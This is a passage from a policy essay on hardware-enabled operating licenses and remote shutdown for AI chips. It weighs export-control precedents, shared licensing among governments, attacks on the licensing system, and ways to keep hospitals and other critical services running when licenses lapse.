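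Sales of Nvidia's H20 chip did not recover. In August 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia asked some suppliers to pause work on it. H20 sales had been $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April. In November, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said they were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. She said large orders had not materialized because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

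It is hard to tell how much fear of a remote shutdown contributed to this fall. China had been promoting its own chips for years, and a regulator with that aim has a reason to exaggerate a security risk. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, which probably contributed. But the dispute shows that a government may turn against a chip because of a mechanism that lawmakers have only proposed.

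### The F-35

America's allies had a similar argument in March 2025. The United States had just suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it, and politicians and commentators in Europe asked whether Washington could also disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to its allies.

No public evidence supports the rumor that the F-35 has a kill switch. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 program has denied it, as have defense officials in Belgium and Switzerland.

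The jets' dependence on the United States, however, is well documented. They need American software updates, spare parts and regularly updated files that help them recognize enemy radars and missiles. An air force that lost this support could still fly its jets at first, but they would become less effective and harder to repair. This resembles an expiring license more than a kill switch, although the jets would lose capability more slowly and less completely than a chip whose license had expired.

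In response to this dependence, Portugal's defense minister cited American unpredictability as a reason for doubt about buying the F-35, and Canada ordered a review of its purchase. Others bought more, including Britain, which announced an order for 12 additional jets that June. Allies' distrust did not lead to widespread abandonment of the F-35, perhaps because few other jets can do the same job. Buyers of AI chips might behave the same way as long as American chips remain clearly better.

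### The withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026

The United States has already used export controls to cut off an AI product that customers were using. On 12 June 2026, the government directed Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

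The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and considered the examples it had seen minor. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day.

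Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold for danger. Given the government's poor relationship with Anthropic, Transformer found it hard to tell whether the government was acting for safety or trying to crush a company it disliked. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog treats export-control law as a strained fit for such an order.

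The same uncertainty about motives would arise if an authority refused an operating license. A refusal for security reasons would look the same to the owner as one meant as punishment, especially if the authority kept its evidence secret.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. If an authority refused to renew a company's licenses for that long, weekly licenses with a two-day reserve would all run out by the ninth day, leaving every chip idle for at least nine more days. With 30-day licenses and the same reserve, about 53% of the chips would stop. With licensing, too, an order aimed at one group of users could affect others. A cloud company that could not separate its foreign customers from its American ones might lose the licenses for whole data centers.

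The Anthropic case is a weak parallel in other ways. The models ran on servers under the company's control, so the government needed the company to carry out the order. Customers could switch the same evening to a competitor's models or to Anthropic's older ones, which Fortune (2026) confirms were unaffected. Nothing suggests the government was trying to extract a concession from foreign buyers. The case is good evidence that Washington may cut off an AI product suddenly and for more people than it intended, but not that it would use licenses to bargain.

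The rules that followed have not made refusals easier to predict. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary" system of oversight for the most advanced models. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that within a few weeks the government had used it to shape how companies released two of the most powerful models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the system is voluntary in name only. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the government had still not published the framework, and that it was unclear which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A company considering a five-year investment in licensed chips would want to know much more about when the authority could refuse a license.

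### Lost customers and new markets

The H20 dispute gives some support to the critics' warning that buyers would turn to other suppliers, and the F-35 debate suggests that even close allies would have doubts. A country might also keep American chips for ordinary work and buy less capable ones for anything it could not risk losing.

Supporters reply that licenses could allow sales that are now forbidden, because an authority that can stop a chip from working after it is sold has less reason to refuse the sale. Petrie and colleagues suggest that governments could require secure, verifiable hardware in countries they trust less and then permit more exports to them, which would open new markets and spread the benefits of AI more widely.

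Whether a buyer welcomes a licensed chip depends on what else it could buy. A company in a country that the United States now bars from buying advanced chips might well accept a revocable chip because its alternative is no chip, particularly if the work could move elsewhere in an emergency. A company in Germany or Japan can already buy the same chip without needing permission to use it, so it would gain nothing from licensing. The supporters' argument is therefore convincing only if governments limit licensing to sales they would otherwise refuse. Extending it to existing customers would create the distrust that critics predict without opening any new market.

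Even the first kind of buyer might refuse. China's regulator objected to the H20 when the alternative was a less capable domestic chip. Petrie and colleagues pointed to the AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 US rule that set security conditions for data centers in a middle group of countries. BIS rescinded it that May, a month after the date on their report.

### One government's permission or everyone's

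Sharing licensing authority among several governments could reassure buyers, because no single government could then cut them off. How well this works depends on how many signatures a license needs.

| A license needs a signature from | Who could cut off a lawful buyer | Who could license a smuggler |
|---|---|---|
| One particular government | That government | That government |
| Any one of five governments | All five, acting together | Any one of them |
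| Any three of five | Any three, acting together | Any three, acting together |
| All five | Any one of them | All five, acting together |

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests an "any one" rule, under which a license from any one of several governments would be enough. A buyer in a dispute with the United States could then ask France or Japan for a license instead. But a government that wanted to attract data centers or help a friendly country could also license chips that all the others wanted to stop.

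This makes the "any one" rule a poor fit for American export controls. If China were one of the signers, it could license every smuggled chip, defeating the controls. If only American allies could sign, their companies would be well protected, but a Chinese buyer would still depend on governments that largely share Washington's policy. The rule makes more sense for chips sold among allies, where the main worry is that one government might misuse its power.

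Requiring every government to approve each license prevents any one state from quietly approving a forbidden project, which suits an international agreement to prevent dangerous AI training. But it also gives each government a veto over everyone's chips. *International Security Applications* describes a particularly dangerous case involving firmware approvals, which would also apply to licenses. A state that had secretly found a way to free its own chips from the controls could refuse to sign for anyone else, stopping its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

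A majority rule avoids both extremes, but works less well with few signers. If there are three blocs and any two can withhold approval, two can do so together to make demands of the third. *International Security Applications* notes that some people might consider such a veto useful, because a group could use it to demand stricter safety or a fairer share of AI's benefits. It may be useful, but it is still coercion, and it would harm the owners of the idle chips.

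Sharing the license key does not help much if one country controls the rest of the system. Under Petrie's firmware design, a government with power over the manufacturer might order it to replace the authority's public key through an update, even if the five signers objected. On hardware, *International Security Applications* advises against letting one bloc design the guarantee processors for another's chips, because a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism could let the first bloc restrict them. Its suggested remedies include a design that rival states develop together, or two processors in each device, one from each bloc, that must agree. With two processors, an ordinary fault that made them disagree would also lock the device for its lawful owner.

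The same paper also suggests that governments commit to using the system only against genuine threats to international security, and write protections against abuse into national law or even their constitutions. Such promises would be worth having, but a government that wants to pressure a buyer can usually cite national security as its reason.

### Attackers outside the system

A hostile state or criminal group with no authority over the chips could still try to stop them from working. Petrie (2025) says that computer defense is usually difficult because the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. The thousands of security blocks on each chip reverse this for a smuggler, but a saboteur can avoid them by attacking something that all the chips depend on.

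Besides the destruction of the authority's keys, the paper lists two attacks that could stop lawful chips: cutting their connection to the authority, and tampering with them during design or manufacture. An attacker who only blocked the network would have to keep it blocked until the reserve ran out. The 2010 attack on Ubisoft would have been far too short, but a state might be able to keep an attack going for longer, or damage the signing servers as well. A criminal group could set the end of the reserve as the deadline for a ransom.

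Tampering during manufacture would be much harder to repair, because the flaw would be in the chips. Petrie recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. *International Security Applications* suggests thorough testing of about one device in 1,000. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 63%

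For 5,000 altered devices it would be over 99%. Sampling therefore protects better against someone who wants to disable many chips than against someone who wants to tamper with a few, provided that the testers recognize the alteration.

The threat tables in Petrie's paper omit the registry of chips and owners, which is an important gap. An attacker who changed the registry could make lawful chips look smuggled, and the authority would then refuse them while its servers, keys and network worked normally. With no outage to notice, the first sign might be complaints from owners, and the authority would have to find the false records before the reserves ran out. The global registry that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would be a more valuable target because it would cover the world's supply of AI chips.

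AI is likely to make such attacks more common, and governments are taking its hacking ability seriously. Reddy reports that the June 2026 executive order told US security agencies to build a classified benchmark to measure it.

If licenses stopped arriving during a diplomatic crisis, an owner might be unable to tell whether the authority had refused them or an attack had blocked them. The authority could falsely blame hackers for its own refusal, or be wrongly blamed for an attack. Petrie and colleagues would like authorities to be able to prove which licenses they have issued and which they have not. A license is itself proof that it was issued, but proving that the authority has issued none for a particular chip is harder, and they leave the method open. Even a partial record would help an owner in a dispute by showing whether the authority was still renewing everyone else's licenses.

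## Keeping critical systems running

If a hospital's chips stop working, the harm depends on what the chips were doing and whether anything else can take over. It matters little to the hospital whether the authority refused the license or an attacker blocked it. Some designs include ways to make a shutdown less disruptive, but each reduces control over smuggled or misused chips.

### Which services use AI chips

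There seems to be no public count of the critical services that depend on AI accelerators. One of the longer lists comes from NVIDIA, which has an interest in the matter. In a post against kill switches, the company says its GPUs are used in CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar tracking and city traffic management, as well as casino machines and game consoles.

That list covers all kinds of GPUs, while most licensing proposals are narrower. CNAS proposed operating licenses mainly for data-center chips. Under such a rule, the GPU inside a scanner would probably not need a license, but the server that analyzes the scanner's images might.

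If the GPU that builds the image stops, a hospital may have no scan at all, whereas if the server stops, doctors still have the scan but lose some help in reading it. For example, Viz.ai sells software that searches brain scans for signs of a blocked artery and alerts a stroke specialist. Without it, radiologists would read the scans in their usual order, and a patient who needed urgent treatment might wait longer.

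Power grids seem less exposed for now. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, describes where industrial systems use AI. Some controllers near the machinery run small prediction models that balance loads or detect faults, while large language models are mostly used in business offices. The small models probably don't need data-center chips, and engineers could do without a maintenance forecast for a few days. But CISA also expects equipment makers to build in AI that can change how machinery is controlled, and losing that AI would be more serious.

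Emergency services mostly use AI to supplement human observation. California's fire agency has used it since 2023 to look for smoke in footage from more than 1,000 cameras. If the AI stopped working, people would still phone in fires, though perhaps later. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put an AI model into operation in February 2025, but still runs its conventional model alongside it.

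Military users may have less time to adapt. The US military's Maven Smart System uses AI to pick out possible targets in images, and NATO bought a version in 2025. Analysts could search the images by hand, but much more slowly. The American government would presumably license its own military's chips readily, but its allies could be less sure of getting licenses.

An accelerator shutdown is hardest to notice when it disables security monitoring, because a lack of alerts could also mean there is nothing to report. An attacker who knew when a company's licenses would expire could wait until then to break in.

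Most of these services have some backup, but backups work less well when many services fail at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations, and some American emergency call centers lost service. An authority that licensed every AI chip could also cause many services to fail at once.

### Chips on site and chips in the cloud

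A hospital that owns its chips can check when their licenses expire and, if the design allows, store spare licenses. If the hospital instead buys an online service, it pays a software company, which rents computing from a cloud company, which owns the chips and deals with the issuing authority. The hospital may not learn that a license is involved until the service stops.

CISA advises operators of critical infrastructure to ask suppliers where their AI models are hosted and whether the product can run on site or without a continuous connection. It also recommends contracts that give the operator control over when AI features are switched off. An operating license would give part of that control to an authority that may have no contract with either the operator or its supplier.

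Renting does help in an outage, because a cloud company can move urgent work to the chips with the most time left on their licenses. In the earlier example of a four-day outage, 71% of the chips kept working, which would probably be plenty for every hospital the company served. The company would have to put hospitals ahead of customers who pay more, and a hospital would want that priority written into its contract.

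### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Engineers who design hazardous equipment choose a safe state for it, the condition it should enter when something fails. A factory press should stop, and a train usually should too, though not in a burning tunnel. An aircraft in flight cannot stop safely, and a hospital ventilator has to keep pumping.

An operating license treats "off" as the safe state for every chip. Turning chips off is a reasonable way to stop misuse, such as a forbidden training run. But a simple license check can't distinguish that run from a program that monitors a chemical plant, and stopping the monitoring program may create a new danger.

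The *Guide to Operational Technology Security* (SP 800-82), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard American reference on protecting the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. NIST puts human safety first and treats unexpected outages of industrial controls as unacceptable, since operators often have to plan a shutdown days or weeks ahead. It also warns that passwords and other access checks must not get in the way of an operator's emergency actions.

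"Zero trust" security resembles operating licenses in that a network keeps checking whether users and devices are entitled to access and never assumes that they are. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) says that blanket use of office-style zero trust in industrial systems is "neither reasonable nor feasible." These systems often run continuously, tolerate interruptions badly and stay in service for decades. If operators lose sight or control of them, the result can be catastrophic.

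CISA's argument also applies to chip licenses, although CISA was not writing about them. Repeated checks are compatible with it, but someone who understands the equipment has to decide what happens when a check fails.

An AI agent whose decisions are easy to reverse may still be dangerous to switch off. Chandra and colleagues overlook this. They rate military uses as a poor fit for their licensing scheme but an agent that allocates a city's or power grid's resources as a strong candidate, partly because its effects are reversible. Their scheme requires less public support to keep an agent running than to start it, so that it doesn't keep switching on and off. But if support falls below the lower threshold, the agent loses its license even if the grid can't manage without it.

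### Nuclear weapons and the always/never problem

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of trying to prevent unauthorized use without blocking authorized use. The military wants a weapon that always works when the president orders its use and never works otherwise. Specialists call this the always/never problem. A lock that makes unauthorized use less likely can also make the weapon more likely to fail when the president orders its use.

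In 1962, President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied troops or terrorists might have seized them. These links are coded locks built into the weapons. Nobody can arm a weapon without the code, and later versions of the lock disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

The people responsible for ensuring that nuclear weapons would always launch when ordered did not necessarily welcome locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that a missing code could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the locks provided almost no protection. Chip owners who feared that a licensing failure would shut down their hardware would have a similar reason to look for a way around the license.

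Britain made a different choice for its missile submarines, whose crews can launch without a code from London. If they needed a code, an enemy could disarm the submarines by destroying London first. Each submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government no longer exists. This is like a license signed in advance for a site that may lose contact, and it relies on trusting the crew.

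The comparison with AI chips fails in several ways. A nuclear weapon is normally locked and sits unused for decades, so the lock disrupts nothing from day to day, whereas a hospital may need its chips at any time. The weapon's code also doesn't expire, so commanders can keep it until they need it, but a chip needs new permission repeatedly. And one government owns the weapon, the lock and the code and employs the guards, while chip licensing would apply to other people's property, often in other countries.

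Guards also shorten the time a weapon's lock must hold, because it only has to delay a thief until soldiers recover the weapon. There may be no one looking for a smuggled chip, so its lock has to hold for as long as the chip is worth using. This longer requirement makes it harder to build in exceptions for lawful users.

### A hospital cut off for five days

Suppose that a hospital has eight GPUs on site to analyze urgent scans, and needs at least four to keep up. Each license adds seven days (T = 7), each chip renews with two days left (B = 2), and a flood cuts the hospital off from the authority for five days (D = 5). If renewals are evenly spread, the formula from the earlier outage examples gives:

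(D − B) ÷ T = (5 − 2) ÷ 7 ≈ 43%

After five days, three or four of the hospital's eight GPUs have stopped, leaving just enough for it to manage. After a sixth day, a total of four or five would have stopped, and the hospital might have only three left.

However, eight GPUs often share one server and start up together, so their licenses would probably expire together. The hospital would then face a 43% chance of losing all eight, and should therefore stagger its renewals.

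American standards allow a hospital's emergency generators ten seconds to take over after a power cut. Under Petrie's 2025 design, an outage that long on the first day of the flood would erase every allowance and stop all eight GPUs unless the server had a battery.

### Ways to soften a stop

#### Longer licenses and larger reserves

With a five-day reserve instead of a two-day one, the hospital would lose no GPUs, but a deliberate halt would take up to 12 days instead of nine. Daily licenses with a five-day reserve would protect the hospital just as well and allow a halt within six days, but the eight GPUs would need 2,920 licenses a year instead of about 417.

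A reserve protects every lawful owner, whatever the chips are for, so nobody has to decide who counts as critical. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests requiring usage reports to stop operators from secretly saving up allowance on idle chips. But these reports would not distinguish a hospital's standby server from a hoarder's, since both would show an idle chip with plenty of allowance left.

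#### Slower running

How much the reduced mode that O'Gara and colleagues allow would help a hospital depends on how soon the hospital needs results. If its software normally takes two minutes to analyze a scan, it would take 10 minutes at a fifth of normal speed. At 1% of normal speed, as in the RAND scheme, it would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, which is too late to be useful for a stroke patient.

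Running chips at a fifth of normal speed might keep an urgent service going, but someone with 5,000 smuggled chips would still have the computing power of 1,000, at least for work that divides easily among chips. Slowing chips down is therefore better suited to making smuggling less profitable than to preventing it.

#### Work that is always allowed

FlexHEG, the design in which a guarantee processor inspects a chip's work, offers the most ambitious alternative. When a license or ruleset expires, the device could fall back on a baseline ruleset, a list of permitted activities that nobody can later revoke. Petrie and colleagues compare this baseline to a bill of rights and suggest two kinds of permission.

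The first would let clusters too small to do anything highly dangerous run any program. The guarantee processor would have to confirm that the cluster was small and that its outside connection was too slow for it to join a larger cluster. The hospital's eight GPUs might qualify, although a tight limit on connection speed could make it hard to transfer large medical images.

Authorities could also approve particular programs by signing a specific model, with specific safeguards, as safe to run on any number of chips. Petrie and colleagues note that if authorities signed most popular models, most chips that only run existing models could work without a license, and only developers would need to apply for one. That would remove much of the danger to critical services, but a hospital would still need a new signature whenever its supplier changed the model.

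These permissions are risky because they are permanent. A model may turn out to be dangerous long after an authority has signed it. Petrie and colleagues also warn that states able to sign their own permissions could undermine international rules. *Technical Options* adds that no one could fix a security flaw in the baseline without the owners' cooperation. It is also hard to set the baseline high enough to protect many people without weakening the whole system.

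Letting everyone run approved models does little harm if the licenses are meant to prevent dangerous training. But if they are meant to keep American chips out of Chinese data centers, it would defeat much of their purpose, because a smuggler could run approved models on stolen chips for years.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests requiring the governments' continuing approval for AI research chips, while keeping chips that run finished AI systems, particularly critical ones, on a baseline that blocks research. This division might suit hospitals and power companies, but the paper describes any baseline as "technically very challenging" for early versions of flexHEG.

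#### Exempt users

A government could exempt some owners from the licensing scheme. CNAS proposed starting with chips exported to places where smuggling is likely, which would spare hospitals in most other countries. Exempting hospitals everywhere would protect them completely from failures at the licensing authority, provided their chips had no license check or a permanent license.

The authority would no longer be able to shut those chips off, which would make them the ones most worth stealing. A smuggler who can pass off a shell company as a data center could also pass one off as a clinic. A real hospital could also buy more chips than it needed and sell the rest.

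Rented computing makes exemptions even harder. The hospital's work may run on a cloud company's chips, alongside work from thousands of other customers. Exempting the hospital would then do nothing, and exempting the cloud company would exempt a whole data center. The exemption would have to follow the work from chip to chip, which needs something like flexHEG's signed programs.

#### Emergency overrides

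American health-privacy rules require hospitals to have a procedure for reaching patients' electronic records in an emergency. Many use "break-glass" access, named after the glass on a fire alarm. It lets a doctor open a record without the usual permission and logs the access for later review.

The method protects patients, but staff can come to rely on it. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006), Røstad and Edsberg examined the logs of a hospital records system. Staff had used the exception routinely, and the log was too large for anyone to check properly.

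A similar override on a chip would let the owner declare an emergency and keep computing. It would have to work without contacting the authority, because it is meant for outages when the authority can't be reached. But while the prospect of a later audit deters a doctor, whom the hospital can identify and dismiss, it wouldn't deter a smuggler, who doesn't expect to be audited and would use the override immediately.

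Limiting the override's length would reduce the damage. If each chip had a single three-day override, the hospital would get through its five-day flood without losing any GPUs, and a smuggler would gain three days. Those extra days would matter mainly to an authority trying to stop a dangerous training run. The hospital would have no override for the next flood unless the authority restored it.

#### Delivery by hand

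When only the connection has failed, a courier can deliver the licenses almost without weakening enforcement, because a stolen license would not work on any other chip. A dishonest courier could still delay the delivery. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that owners of air-gapped chips could request licenses by submitting their device IDs through email or a website.

*Technical Options* also mentions data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. A secure site could use one to receive frequent licenses with no risk of secrets leaving by the same route. This would suit the 2024 firmware design but not the main 2025 design, whose nonces have to leave the site first.

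### What the designs leave open

Most of these options appear in the published designs, but they are usually described in only a sentence or two. The hospital's engineers could not yet work out from these descriptions what would happen in a flood.

| Option | Where it appears | What remains unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Longer licenses and reserves | Petrie's 2024 and 2025 papers | How many spare licenses an owner may hold, and an exact license length for critical users |
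| Slower running | O'Gara and colleagues, and the RAND scheme | A speed that keeps urgent services usable |
| Work that is always allowed | The flexHEG papers | The largest permitted cluster, and who may sign programs as safe |
| Exempt users | CNAS, by destination and type of chip, and flexHEG, by research or everyday use | How to recognize a hospital or other critical user |
| Emergency override | None of these designs | Who may use it, for how long, and who checks afterward |
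| Delivery by hand | Petrie's papers and *Technical Options* | Who delivers, and how quickly |

The missing override is surprising because overrides are common in hospitals and NIST clearly warns against obstructing emergency actions. The designers may have left it out because they were trying to keep chips from well-funded smugglers, and any override would help them. But a short override would serve Petrie's own goal of protecting legitimate use.

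### Working without the chips

Operators can also prepare to manage without AI, which does not weaken enforcement. CISA tells them to ensure that any process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control, and to decide in advance when to switch. It also recommends limiting AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved. Following this advice helps protect operators against an expired license and other causes of outages, such as a fire in the server room.

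CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. The hospital faces a similar risk. Its radiologists can read scans without the software today because they did so for years, but a radiologist who has always had the software may be much slower without it, and the hospital may no longer employ enough people for the extra work. Regular practice, such as one shift a month with the software switched off, would help, and the hospital would also learn how many GPUs it needs to get through a flood.
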